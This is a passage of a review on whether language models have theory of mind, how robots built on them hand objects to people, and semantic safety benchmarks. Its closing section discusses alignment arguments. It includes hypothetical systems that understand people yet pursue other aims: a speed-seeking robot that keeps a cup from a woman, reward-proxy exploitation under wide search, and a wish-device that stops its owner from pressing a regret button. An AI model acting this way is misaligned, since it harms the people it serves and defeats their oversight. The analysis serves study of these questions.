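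Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to both models and people. According to Hu, Sosa and Ullman, GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests, such as "My cup's empty" said to somebody holding a coffee pot. This was a better comparison than Kosinski's, but it couldn't answer Ullman's objection, because a model may match human scores using a method that fails when somebody changes the story. Most researchers nevertheless kept using false-belief tests, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers.

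### Answering questions and acting on the answers

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that language models infer what a character knows but then fail to apply it when they predict or judge what the character does. For example, suppose a colleague refills a woman's cup with hot coffee while she is out. A model may correctly say that she doesn't know the coffee is hot, but then predict that she will blow on it before drinking.

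A 2024 position paper by Riemer and colleagues argues more broadly that theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. It distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to track or predict what others think and do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to use those inferences to make sensible decisions. A model that predicts the woman will burn her mouth, but controls a robot that hands her the cup without warning her, has the literal kind and lacks the functional kind.

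By this definition, *SimpleToM* reveals a gap within literal theory of mind, since all its questions are about somebody else. A model could close that gap and still fail to use its predictions when choosing how to act. Only functional theory of mind is useful to a robot that hands over coffee, but it depends on the literal kind, so both are worth testing.

### Do small changes still break them?

Ullman's stories may be in the training data of newer models, so De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave these stories to four *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

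Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on the ordinary Sally and Anne stories, on a second-order question. The altered stories were harder. Each had two questions, and each question earned one point for a correct answer with a correct explanation, or half a point for a near miss. In five of the stories, the character had a reason not to be fooled or could not use a sign. For example, a box labelled as shoes is see-through, a friend has told the character to ignore the label, or the character packed the box himself. In the other two, Lin moves Adu's flower while Adu is at school but puts it somewhere in plain view.

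| | Five stories about labels, signs and messages (out of 10) | Flower moved to an aquarium (out of 2) | Flower moved to the top of a suitcase (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 | 0 |

With its reasoning off, Claude said that a man who had just put toys in a box would believe his own label and expect to find shoes inside. When the researchers asked why, it corrected its answer, explaining that he would remember the toys. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could already solve the problem but didn't do so reliably. They think reasoning mostly makes models more reliable, rather than giving them a new way to think about minds.

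Reasoning hardly helped with the flower stories, however. When Adu comes home, he should see the flower on the suitcase as soon as he walks in. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that he would go to the chest where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people solve these stories by picturing the room, which a model working from words can't easily do. The same models coped with the see-through box, but that story states that you can see what is inside, whereas the flower stories leave the reader to infer what the character can see.

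The stories may also be flawed. In both, Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room", and the question is where he "will look for" the flower. A reader could reasonably conclude that he hasn't spotted it yet. No people took the test, so nobody knows how many would give the expected answer.

De Haan and colleagues also report more troubling results, which Kim and colleagues obtained in 2025 with slightly older models. One of the benchmarks, ParaphrasedToMi, contains reworded stories in the style of the Sally-Anne test. The character has a false belief in some stories and a true belief in others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three OpenAI models, two of which have a setting for how much reasoning they do.

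| | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

As o3-mini reasoned more, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell by about as much on true-belief questions. It had become much more likely to treat people as mistaken, like the children who say Maxi will look in the wrong box even when nobody has moved his chocolate. A household robot with this tendency would keep warning the woman about coffee she had just poured. A researcher who used only false-belief stories would have missed the problem and concluded that o3-mini had nearly mastered theory of mind.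 More reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since o1 improved on true beliefs.

A single word can also make a model more likely to attribute a false belief to a character. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used 192 short passages in which somebody moves an object while another character either watches or doesn't. The last sentence was either "Dave thinks the book is in the" or "Dave looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the old and new locations. The word "thinks" made models favour the old location more, even when Dave had seen the book move. Before its later stages of training, the largest model, Olmo2 13b, did better than chance on false beliefs with "thinks" but worse than chance with "looks for".

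Some of this is sensible. By Grice's maxims, a speaker who knew that Dave was right would probably have said that he "knows" where the book is, so "thinks" hints at a mistake. But the maxims don't explain another result. The researchers also asked about the character who had moved the book. He couldn't be wrong about where it was, but the model's answer still shifted depending on whether Dave had been watching, so the model had evidently mixed up what the two men knew.

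### What she used to believe

The stories so far are about what somebody believes at one moment, but people's beliefs can change during a conversation. Suppose the woman reaches for the bare side of her cup and the robot tells her that the coffee is hot. To learn from the episode, the robot has to remember that she didn't know this when she reached.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested this kind of memory in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*. They had a language model play both parts in conversations where one character learns something halfway through. In one example, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day and learns from the manager, Ben, that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. They then asked six models multiple-choice questions about what Alex had believed before, what he believes now, and when he changed his mind. Each question had four options,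 so a model that guessed would score 25%.

The models averaged 67.5% on questions about when a character's belief changed and 63.9% on what the character believed afterwards, but only 27.7% on what the character had believed before. They scored 44.7% on ordinary false-belief questions. The lowest score for earlier beliefs, 12.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, is well below chance, so the model must have systematically chosen particular wrong answers, most likely the character's new belief.

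Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to recency, with new information displacing the old as it does in human memory. They say the problem persists in larger models, which suggests to them that size isn't the cause, but their figures show that size helps. The two largest models scored about 40% on earlier beliefs, compared with 12% and 16% for the two smallest, and the larger models had a narrower gap between their scores on old and new beliefs.

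We can probably infer little from these results about the best models of late 2026. The six models tested were GPT-4o-mini and models from Meta's Llama family and from Mistral. None was a reasoning model, and several date from 2024. Language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. Nobody has shown that people would find the questions easy, because the researchers left a human comparison for later work.

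### Choosing the same word without talking

To get away from familiar stories altogether, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had models play a game. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and a list of four words. They win if they choose the same word, but they can't communicate. For instance, one plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what:

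- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "stitches", which suits them both.
- If the tailor knows that she is playing with a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about her, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon can't guess "fabric", and the tailor can work that out.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and choose the neutral word, "bicycle".

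Each player also knows how much the other has been told. This tests functional theory of mind, because a player has to choose her own action based on what her partner knows. The giver and receiver in a handover have to do the same.

The researchers ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of them, chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models did so in only about 20% to 30% of games. That is still better than random choice, which would bring both players to the expected word in about 6% of games. The failures usually came from the better-informed player, who chose her own word or the shared one, as if the surgeon knew about her.

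When neither player knew anything about the other, most models hardly ever succeeded unless they were instructed to think about what the other player knew. Even with that hint, their success rates were mostly 10% to 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled here without the hint. In many of the failed games, a model's written reasoning correctly described what each player knew, but the model still chose the wrong word, which is the gap Riemer and colleagues had in mind.

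Gemini's lead may be exaggerated. It wrote the word lists that all the models used and also judged their reasoning, so its own opinion partly determined which words counted as suiting both professions. Playing with a copy of itself also helps, because two identical programs tend to have the same associations. And "bicycle" isn't obviously the right answer, since a player who knows nothing about her partner might choose "stitches" because it goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel." That doesn't explain most failures in this situation, where at least one of the players had picked the word for her own profession. But people haven't played the game yet, and they might do the same.

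### Games against people's scores

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models. Both the people and the models played against computer programs, but the people thought their opponent was human.

In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by shirking when the employer doesn't inspect. The program playing the employer adapted to the employee's past choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect what the employee expected. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds. Some models played again, prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. The table gives average payoffs per round on a scale from 0 to 1.

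| | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people, and neither did GPT-4.1 with the extra prompt. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99% of rounds, even though the employer was certain to notice.

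With the extra prompt, DeepSeek and Gemini both earned far more than before, even though DeepSeek predicted the employer's moves no better than chance and Gemini did worse than chance. Only GPT-4.1 predicted them better than chance. Payoffs also tended to be higher in groups that switched more often between working and shirking, so part of the benefit may have come from no longer doing the same thing every time, rather than from thinking about the opponent.

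To look beyond the payoffs, the researchers fitted mathematical models to each player's choices. In the simplest model, the player learns which moves have brought good payoffs and ignores the opponent. In a more advanced one, the player tracks what the opponent usually does, and in the most advanced, the player also allows for how their own moves affect the opponent. The most advanced model fitted people and GPT-5 best. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek were closest to the simplest model, but it reproduced their behaviour badly because it predicted that they would gradually work more, which they never did.

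The second game was rock-paper-scissors, but the models' version used letters instead of the usual words. The opponents reasoned at three depths. The shallowest didn't anticipate the player, and the deepest expected the player to anticipate it. Against the deeper opponents, DeepSeek did much worse, people did slightly worse, and GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 also scored higher than people at every depth.

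This is the strongest sign so far of functional theory of mind in a language model, but the comparison with people wasn't fair. The language models were given a record of the last ten rounds before each choice, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. The opponents were programs with fixed rules, so a player could win by spotting patterns in their moves without attributing beliefs to them. According to the fitted models, GPT-5 judged its opponents' depth more accurately than people did. But the GPT-5 runs that adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher, and the same was true of people. Sohail and colleagues collected the language model data between August and October 2025, and all four language models now have successors.

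### Looking inside

Performance can't show how a model gets its answers, so some researchers study its internal activity or how its abilities develop. Sohail and colleagues cite work on several open models in which some internal activity corresponds to the model's ability to represent another person's perspective. The share of activity that does so is greater in larger models. Other work they cite suggests that theory of mind depends on a very small, localised set of a model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts.

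A correspondence between a model's internal activity and someone's beliefs doesn't alone show that the model uses that activity to answer questions. To find out, researchers have to alter the activity or the model's parameters and check whether only its answers about beliefs change. Outside researchers can do this only with open models. Sohail and colleagues say it is still unknown whether large closed models, such as GPT-5, contain similar patterns.

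Rivière and colleagues tested two families of open models at many points during training. Neither a larger model nor more training text was enough on its own. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, stayed at chance on the false-belief passages whatever their size, and so did the smallest Olmo2. The two larger Olmo2 models improved late in training, when they could generally already answer simpler questions about the same passages, such as who had moved the book and where it had been at the start. This order fits the idea that following beliefs builds on following events. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, helped Olmo2 13b most on false-belief passages without the word "thinks", which are the hardest to pass by a shortcut.

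### Competence, pattern matching or poor tests

If models only match patterns from familiar stories, they should do well only on tests that resemble those stories. The results for Sam's transparent bag and Claude's mistake about the suitcase fit this explanation. Rocca and colleagues think that earlier scores may partly reflect familiar story templates. But their best result counts against the explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always won two versions of a game that isn't a story. Claude's full score on five newly written alterations also counts against it. These models may have learned more general patterns, but a pattern general enough to work in new situations is hard to tell apart from a theory.

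De Haan and colleagues believe that models have much of the ability but don't always use it. If so, the models' mistakes should be occasional slips that become rarer with time to reason or a hint. Claude's reconsideration of the box of toys fits this well, as does Gemini's need for a reminder about what its partner knew. But slips shouldn't all go the same way. Every model failed the suitcase story, Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance on questions about earlier beliefs, and o3-mini wrongly treated more people as mistaken the longer it reasoned. These errors look more systematic than accidental.

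Other researchers doubt that the tests can settle the question. At a workshop in January 2026, the psychologist Geoff Bird urged computer scientists to abandon inadequate tests. The workshop's editors, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), write in *ToM4AI 2026* of a "ravine" between scientists' and engineers' ideas of what theory of mind is. If the tests measure too little, a model's score should depend heavily on which test it takes, and GPT-4o's does. It scored 98% on one benchmark in Kim and colleagues' comparison, about 60% on ParaphrasedToMi, and 11% on another that gives credit only when the model answers every question about a conversation correctly.

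Yet the scores are related. In the same comparison, reasoning models mostly beat the others across several benchmarks, which would be odd if the tests had nothing in common. The only ability they all test may be following a complicated text. De Haan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since 2023 to models becoming more powerful in general.

Shortcuts still seem the better explanation for small models. Uneven competence fits the strongest models' results better, but this judgement is tentative because few studies have tested them alongside people. A more decisive experiment would use pairs of cases that look alike but require opposite actions. For example, a colleague could refill the woman's cup with hot coffee while she is out in one case and while she watches in the other. The system would have to warn her in the first case and hand over the cup without a warning in the second,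 and people would have to take the same test.

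## Do robots built on these models handle things as people expect?

A language model may correctly predict that people want their coffee kept upright, but it needs a camera to find the cup and an arm to hand it over. Engineers connect these parts in two main ways. In one, the model fills in a form about the object, and a separate planner uses the answers to choose a movement. In the other, a vision-language-action model produces the movement directly.

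For the coffee request, the form might list the cup on the left, the side as the part to grip, the handle as the part to leave free, "upright" as the orientation, and limits on tilt and speed. The planner discards every movement that breaks a limit and picks the quickest of the rest.

To follow the instruction "don't spill", a robot's planner needs a numerical limit on the cup's acceleration, which it can't calculate without data on how full the cup is. When a level cup speeds up, the coffee rises at the back, and the slope of its surface equals the cup's acceleration divided by gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). Suppose the cup is 8 centimetres across and the coffee comes to 1 centimetre below the rim. The surface can rise 1 centimetre over the 4 centimetres from the middle to the edge, a slope of 0.25, so the arm can accelerate at up to 2.45 metres per second squared and carry the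 cup 60 centimetres in about one second. If the coffee comes to 2 millimetres below the rim, the limit drops to 0.49 metres per second squared and the same journey takes 2.2 seconds. (These figures are invented and ignore sloshing.)

A vision-language-action model has no form for an engineer to inspect, so nobody can look up how much tilt it will allow.

### From a spoken wish to a grip

Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, in *Intent-Handover*, describe a robot arm that uses the first approach. A person can name an object or just say what she wants to do, such as drink water. The robot then goes through these steps:

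1. A speech recogniser writes down the request, and a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) describes the objects on the table.
2. A reasoning model fills in a template with the object, the part the robot should grip and the part the person will hold. For somebody who wants to knock in nails, these are the hammer, its head and its handle.
3. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible result step by step, predicts how the person's hand will hold the object. The team trained it on 400 recordings of people grasping things.
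4. The robot takes a stored list of possible grips for that object and discards any that are too wide for its gripper or that touch the part the person needs. Of the rest, it picks the one with the lowest value of cos θ − d. Here θ is the angle between the directions in which the gripper and the hand approach, and d is the distance between their centres.
5. A camera locates the person's shoulders, elbows and wrists. The robot brings the object to where she can take it with her elbow bent at about 90 degrees, and turns it to fit her hand.
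6. The gripper opens when a sensor measures a force above a set level.

Suppose the woman will take her cup by the handle. If the gripper holds the far side, θ is 180 degrees and the two centres are 0.1 metres apart, so the grip scores −1 − 0.1, or −1.1. A grip from the side, at 90 degrees and 0.12 metres, scores −0.12. The robot chooses the far side because its score is lower. On an object as small as a cup, the angle matters much more than the distance.

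In step 5, if the person's upper arm is 30 centimetres long and her forearm is 25, the robot should offer the cup √(30² + 25²), or about 39, centimetres in front of her. This distance suits a healthy arm, but the robot would offer the cup at the same distance to someone who can't bend her elbow to a right angle.

The robot now holds the cup within the person's easy reach, with the handle free and the gripper away from her fingers. But the template omits what is in the cup, and the formulas for the final pose don't require the cup to stay level. The robot turns the cup according to how she holds her hand, so if her forearm slopes, the cup of coffee may tilt too.

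### Which expectations people noticed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the person's part and the person's hand both matter by switching each off separately. Thirty people aged 22 to 35 each took 20 objects from the robot, five from the full system and five from each of three reduced versions. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale for the comparisons the researchers tested.

| | Full system | Ignores the part the person needs | Ignores the person's hand | Ignores both |
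|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.8 | 5.0 | – | 4.6 |
| Reliability | 5.6 | 5.3 | – | 4.7 |
| Benevolence | 5.3 | 5.2 | – | 5.0 |
| Safety | 6.1 | – | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Comfort | 5.6 | – | 5.4 | 4.8 |

People thought a robot that blocked the handle was less competent, but not significantly less well-meaning. When the gripper came near their fingers, they felt much less safe but found the handover about as comfortable, perhaps because they could adjust their own hand. Comfort fell significantly only when the robot took neither the handle nor their fingers into account. So leaving the handle free doesn't make up for crowding someone's fingers. But the study compares the system only with weakened versions of itself, so it doesn't show that this robot is better than others.

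The full system chose the right object and part in 132 of 150 handovers (88%). It delivered 110 of those 132 objects, so 73% of all handovers succeeded. Most of the misunderstandings happened when several objects on the table suited the request. A robot that asks when it is unsure, as one using KnowNo does, could probably have avoided many of them.

The team's earlier paper, *A Generative System for Robot-to-Human Handovers* (2025), tested eight open models on choosing both the right object and the hand the person held out. On the vaguest requests, the best of them, Gemma 2, was right 44% of the time. The rise from 44% to 88% may overstate the progress, because the later test put only three objects on the table and didn't require the model to tell left from right.

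### Watching her eyes and her hand

A robot can also narrow the options by watching where the person looks. Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, tracked people's eyes as they looked at a cluttered table on a screen, often with two of the same object on it. The system picked the right object 48% of the time from words alone, 83% from gaze alone, and 96% from both. With two similar cups on the desk, a robot may therefore identify the one the woman wants more reliably from her glance than from her words.

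Ten people then used the whole system. They were mostly pleased with it except for its speed, since a handover took around 50 seconds. The robot spent much of that time predicting how the person would hold the object. When people said which part they wanted to hold, such as a mug's handle, the robot could skip the prediction, and the handover time fell from 55 seconds to 43.

*Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers on Legged Manipulators* (Tulbure, Scheidemann and colleagues, 2026) presents AFT-Handover, a system that uses a language model to reason by analogy. It stores maps of where people touch a mug, a hammer, a pan and a bottle, taken from an earlier project in which people gripped objects coated with heat-sensitive paint. Given a new object and its purpose, the language model picks the most similar stored object and matches their parts, such as a pan's handle and a mug's handle. A second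 network copies the touch map onto the new object, and the robot grips it where people usually don't touch it.

Fourteen people compared AFT-Handover with *LLM-Handover* (2025), in which a language model reasons about an object's parts without using information from a similar object. They reported having to change their grip before using the object in 8% of handovers with AFT-Handover and 19% with LLM-Handover; for the mug, the figures were 0% and 21%. Ten of the fourteen preferred AFT-Handover overall, but at least ten would have picked it about 9% of the time if everyone had chosen at random.

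A map of where people usually touch a hammer is an average, but a person pulling out a nail may hold the hammer differently from one driving it in. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model describe several grips and an image generator draw a hand using each one. Software then works out the hand's pose in each picture. During the handover, the robot chooses the pose closest to that of the person's hand and presents the object to fit, tracking the hand as it moves.

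Twelve people each took five objects from this system, GENESIS-Handover, and the same five from AFT-Handover, making 60 handovers per system. Raters who didn't know which system was which judged videos of the handovers by how much people had to adjust the object before using it.

| | No adjustment | Small | Big | Unusable without starting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESIS-Handover | 16 | 30 | 11 | 3 |
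| AFT-Handover | 6 | 28 | 21 | 5 |

Ten of the twelve people thought GENESIS-Handover understood their task better, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Eight preferred it overall, but a majority that small could easily arise by chance. Even the better system got only about a quarter of its handovers exactly right.

These studies report very different results for AFT-Handover. In the system's own study, people reported changing their grip in 8% of handovers, while in the later one, 26 of 60 handovers (43%) needed a big adjustment or failed. The first study used a fixed arm and a handover spot that people knew in advance, and it relied on their own reports. The second used a legged robot and outside raters. Either the setup or the rating method could account for much of the gap, so percentages from separate handover studies are a poor way to rank systems. *R2HandoverSim*, by Zhang, Dhafer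 and colleagues, proposes a shared simulation for comparing such systems and reports that its results correlate with real-world evaluations.

People found the mug no easier to use with the new method than before, and at least once the robot presented it upside down with the handle free. One participant took this as a sign that the robot didn't understand the task. The robot HERB's planner made the same mistake in 2011. Scheidemann and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't enforce unstated physical constraints, such as which way up an object should be. Its language models could presumably have produced the information that a mug for drinking stays upright, but the system only queried them about how people hold one.

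### Hot coffee and small children

A handful of household objects can't cover the rarer things people expect, such as that nobody will hand a child a hot cup of coffee. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, uses the term *semantic action safety* for respecting physical safety in open-ended, everyday settings. It distinguishes this from the older concerns of robot safety, such as avoiding obstacles and limiting contact forces, which a robot could satisfy while still giving the child the coffee.

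Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure how well models recognise such dangers. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) based the second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, on reports from American hospital emergency departments. One report describes a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A model turned the reports into written scenarios and possible actions, and other models made videos and images. The results are for models available in September 2025.

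| Task | Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest injury from a written description | 319 | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge whether a proposed action changes the danger | 319 | 74% correct for the best model |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | 287 | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only at things a robot can handle within its stated limits | 164 | Limits broken in 38.6% of cases by the best model and 75% by the worst |

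The models therefore did better at recognising a danger than at judging how an action would affect it. A robot needs both skills to choose whether to hand the child the cup, put it on a low table or put it on a high shelf.

No people took the test in the main results, so the 92.3% can't be compared with a human score. Five people labelled each scenario, and the researchers dropped scenarios where the labels varied too much. This makes the answers more reliable but removes the cases where people's expectations differ. The companies have since released newer models, which may well do better.

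In the pointing task, the model's instruction describes the robot's body. One robot had a simple clamp that couldn't hold objects with off-centre weight, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip. Another had a gripper that mustn't touch anything hot from friction. A model was asked to point to the things this gripper could touch. It identified a smoking rope and reasoned correctly that the gripper had to avoid it, but then pointed to the rope because it had misread the request as asking for the things the gripper mustn't touch.

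Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors with only 200 training examples. They taught a robotics model to list every object in the picture and mark each as allowed or forbidden before answering, then used reinforcement learning to penalise forbidden choices. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the others, and its written reasoning was half as long as before. The training had no significant effect on how accurately the model pointed, which suggests that it did not avoid breaking limits just by not pointing at anything.

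### Rules a robot can read

Engineers can also write what they expect in ordinary sentences and give these to the model along with the request. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a set of rules a robot constitution. They derive the rules from examples, whereas the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, after whom the tests are named, gave his fictional robots a few abstract laws. A model takes undesirable situations, writes rules that would prevent them and summarises the rules. Another procedure then automatically amends the constitution so that decisions based on it agree better with the answers in the first ASIMOV test. It can also improve constitutions that people wrote.

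A language model can interpret "keep the cup upright" much as a person would, which makes the older problems with rules less serious. The engineer also doesn't have to think of every exception, because the examples include some he would have missed.

But somebody still has to choose the examples. A constitution built from hospital reports would contain many rules about scalds and few about which way a handle should point, because a badly placed handle rarely sends anyone to hospital. Rules can also conflict. A planner can report that no path satisfies two limits at once, while a model that reads the rules as sentences may break one without reporting the conflict.

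### Not knowing, not seeing and not managing

When a robot hands someone a cup badly, it may lack information about how people expect to be handed a cup, the fact that makes that expectation apply, or the skill to carry out the movement. Any of these problems can cause a spill, but each needs a different fix.

**Not knowing what people expect.** Tulbure and colleagues asked systems where to grip a spoon that somebody wanted to use to open a jar. One system, AFT-Handover, chose an acceptable grip in 21% of cases with GPT-4o and 34% with GPT-5, because the language model kept predicting that the person would use the bowl of the spoon rather than the end of the handle. When the researchers gave the system the correct map of where a person would hold the spoon, it succeeded 93% of the time. They found no such errors in the language model's reasoning about ordinary uses, such as drinking from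 a mug. So current models seem to know the usual expectations about everyday objects and to lack mainly the unusual ones.

A robot can mishandle an object because its model misses a relevant fact. The model may correctly state that a full cup needs slow, level handling and still treat a full mug as empty, because a camera beside the mug can't see into it. The ASIMOV results suggest that perception often falls short even when nothing is hidden. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on videos than on written scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped less, though Google's own models generated both the scenarios and the videos, which may have helped it. The written scenarios also state the relevant facts outright, so they mostly don't test whether a model would notice them.

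More knowledge about coffee won't help a robot that can't tell whether there is any in the cup. The robot could look into the cup from above or weigh it while lifting it, since 200 millilitres of coffee adds about 200 grams. If a person hands it the cup, the speed of her movement is also evidence, as the cup-handover experiment showed. If the robot still can't tell, it can assume the cup is full and move more slowly, which takes an extra second or so.

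A robot can also watch for mistakes as it moves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model released in July 2026 that takes in text, images, video and sound and outputs text, so another program has to move the arm. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model can detect spills, slips and misaligned objects from live video, whereas the previous version judged success from still pictures. Google also claims significant gains in following safety instructions and in handling closeness to people. Detecting a slip early could let the robot prevent a spill instead of having to clean it up.

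Of the 132 requests that Intent-Handover understood, 22 still failed, mostly because the arm couldn't follow any path to the grip the system had chosen. Tulbure and colleagues likewise attribute most of their walking robot's difficulties to imprecise arm movements and poor grip options, rather than to the reasoning about which part of an object to leave free.

Intent-Handover failed at 18 handovers because of misunderstanding and 22 because of movement, which only weakly supports the idea that robots now understand requests well and fail only at movement. In Tulbure and colleagues' comparison of grips, supplying the correct touch maps raised AFT-Handover's success from 86% to 95%, so more than half of its errors came from working out which part the person would hold. The rest came from locating the parts and from having too few grips to choose from. The comparison counted only where the robot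 gripped the object, so it left out most of what makes a handover difficult.

People who took objects from these robots complained mainly about how the robots moved. About three-quarters of GENESIS-Handover's users found it slow, and as many were unsure when it would let go, because the system had no explicit strategy for releasing the object and did not signal when it was about to do so. This is a nuisance when the object is a hammer, but it can cause a spill when the object is a cup of coffee, because a person who thinks the robot is still holding the cup may loosen their grip just as the gripper opens.

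## Does knowing what people expect make a system act on it?

A robot may know that the woman wants her coffee kept level, see that the cup is full and be able to carry it steadily, but still tilt it because its training rewarded speed. Improving its knowledge, cameras and arm wouldn't fix that. Researchers in AI alignment have argued for years about whether a system that understands people will also do what they want. The argument used to be about hypothetical machines, but there is now some evidence from language models.

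### Why understanding might not be enough

Some people see no problem here. If a machine is too stupid to understand what we mean, they say, it is too stupid to be dangerous, and if it is clever enough to be dangerous, it will understand us. In the early 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, answered with an argument that runs roughly like this:

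1. A system capable enough to be dangerous can work out what people mean and want.
2. Working this out changes what the system believes. What it aims for depends on how people built or trained it.
3. The designers have to set that aim early, before the system understands human values and while they can't state those values exactly themselves.
4. Judged by the aim the system already has, switching to a different one would usually be a loss. So the system has no reason to switch when it later learns what its designers meant.
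5. A capable system can therefore know exactly what people wanted and pursue something else.

A robot that aims only for speed could use its knowledge that the woman hates spills to predict that she will grab at a tilted cup, and then swing the cup out of her reach. Telling it "do what I mean" doesn't obviously help, because the engineer still has to turn those words into a goal for the robot, and that goal may differ slightly from what he meant.

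MIRI's researchers also gave a reason to expect beliefs to improve faster than aims. A robot that believes full cups weigh no more than empty ones will fumble them whatever its aim, so almost any training that rewards success will correct the belief. But a robot that doesn't try to avoid spills can predict them as accurately as one that does, and it will learn to avoid them only if somebody trains it to.

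Critics reply that somebody can. If half the training examples penalise spills, ignoring spills lowers the robot's score as much as misjudging weights does, and later training can correct the smaller mistakes that remain. MIRI's side answers that training responds only to behaviour. One robot might keep cups level because it dislikes spills, and another might do so because it wants something quite different and keeping cups level scores well. They would get identical scores, just as the three women who levelled a cup 88% of the time looked identical to the robot watching them, and would differ only in situations that training didn't cover. This argument shows that training could produce the second robot but not how likely that is, and much of the dispute is about that likelihood.

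### What GPT-4 changed

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it followed ordinary instructions well and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Some critics argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. The critics distinguished three achievements:

- The system knows what people value, in some form that may be hidden inside it.
- People have a function they can consult. They describe an outcome, and the function rates it about as well as an ordinary person would.
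- The system tries to bring about what the function rates highly.

The critics didn't claim that MIRI had expected the first to be hard, but they said its older writings had treated the second as hard too, and that GPT-4 had nearly achieved it. The engineer who wrote penalties for tilted cups, blocked handles and wet fingertips could now describe his five handovers to a language model and ask which one the woman would like best. The model would presumably pick the one that his own scores had never ranked first.

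MIRI's researchers answered that they had always expected capable AI to predict human judgements. They argued that the complexity of human values matters because training is less likely to hit a detailed target by luck, which makes the third achievement harder. They compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful but were never the obstacle.

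They also pointed out that an engineer could always have phoned a good judge, and that this wouldn't have made his machine act on the answer. The comparison seems unfair because a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model can rate thousands of possible movements as the robot plans. The model's ratings can therefore be used as a reward function, unlike advice given over the phone.

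A more serious objection is that the model predicts which answers people would approve of, and approval is only a proxy for what is good for them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model rates one bad movement in 10,000 above every good one. If the robot considers five bad movements alongside the good ones, it has about a 0.05% chance of meeting such an error. If it considers 100,000 bad movements, it will meet about ten such errors and choose one of them. So a model that is reliable enough for choosing between a few sensible handovers may be unsafe for a robot that searches widely for the highest score. In an extreme case from Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the device avoids futures in which its owner presses a "regret" button, and a burning beam kills him before he can reach it.

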